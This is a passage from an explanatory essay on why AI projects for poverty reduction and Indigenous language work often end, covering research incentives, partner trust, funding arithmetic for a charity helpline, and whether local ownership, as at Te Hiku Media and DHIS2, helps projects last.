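Universities reward frequent, novel papers, but a useful system may take two years of fieldwork and lead to one paper. Partners are often wary because earlier researchers interviewed them, published and disappeared. One team spent six months helping an organisation work out what data it had, then found that nobody had collected the data the project needed. Another team needed a year to earn enough trust to see an organisation's sensitive records, and eventually placed a student there as an intern.

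Projects that launch still need people to run them, but students graduate, grants expire, and the only person who understood the code takes another job. Majumdar reports that 55% of these projects receive less than $250,000 in total. Suppose a charity receives $250,000 and spends $170,000 building and testing a helpline. If an engineer, a language checker and running costs come to $60,000 a year, the remaining $80,000 lasts 16 months. Changing the language model in that time would mean paying for more tests.

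The interviewees most often advised giving the partner something useful, such as a simple chart, in the first few weeks, before any difficult technical work. They also recommended working through people in medicine or social work whom the partner already trusts. The study covers only researchers' views, and a clinic might give a different reason why a project stopped.

Larger reviews don't fill this gap. In *Scaling AI Solutions for Poverty Reduction*, Adan examines 60 projects from 2010 to 2020 and rates technological fit as the most important factor in their success. The review included only projects with at least 12 months of documented data and some measure of impact. Most projects that ended early would not have qualified, so the review can't explain why projects end.

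### Did local ownership make projects last?

Te Hiku has existed for more than 35 years and has done speech work for about eight, much of it with government money. Papa Reo, Te Hiku's programme to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools, is a seven-year state-funded project and the only one of its kind not led by a university, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. MBIE, the ministry that funds Papa Reo, describes a further project that would use the speech tools to support climate research in *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*. *Mā tēnei pūtea e Ora tonu ai ngā Ratonga Pāpāho Māori* (Waenga, 2026) reports that New Zealand's 2026 budget also set aside $48 million over four years for Māori media in general.

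Few communities in poorer countries could count on a state like New Zealand's. Even there, the Waikato voice model runs on computing power that a local company, Catalyst IT, donated for one year. Three tribes would act as guardians and decide who may use the voice, but somebody would still have to pay for the servers after that year.

Local ownership and good funding also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which keeps a project going. Te Hiku had staff, an archive and a reputation long before it had any AI, and these probably helped it win grants and keep control. DHIS2 has lasted about 20 years with heavy support from foreign donors, while each country's health ministry runs its own copy. No study has followed similar projects under local and outside ownership to see which survive.

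Still, when the money runs short, an owner can move to a cheaper model, look for another funder, or keep the recordings and wait. A clinic that hosted someone else's pilot usually has no rights to the data or the code, so it can only go back to what it did before.
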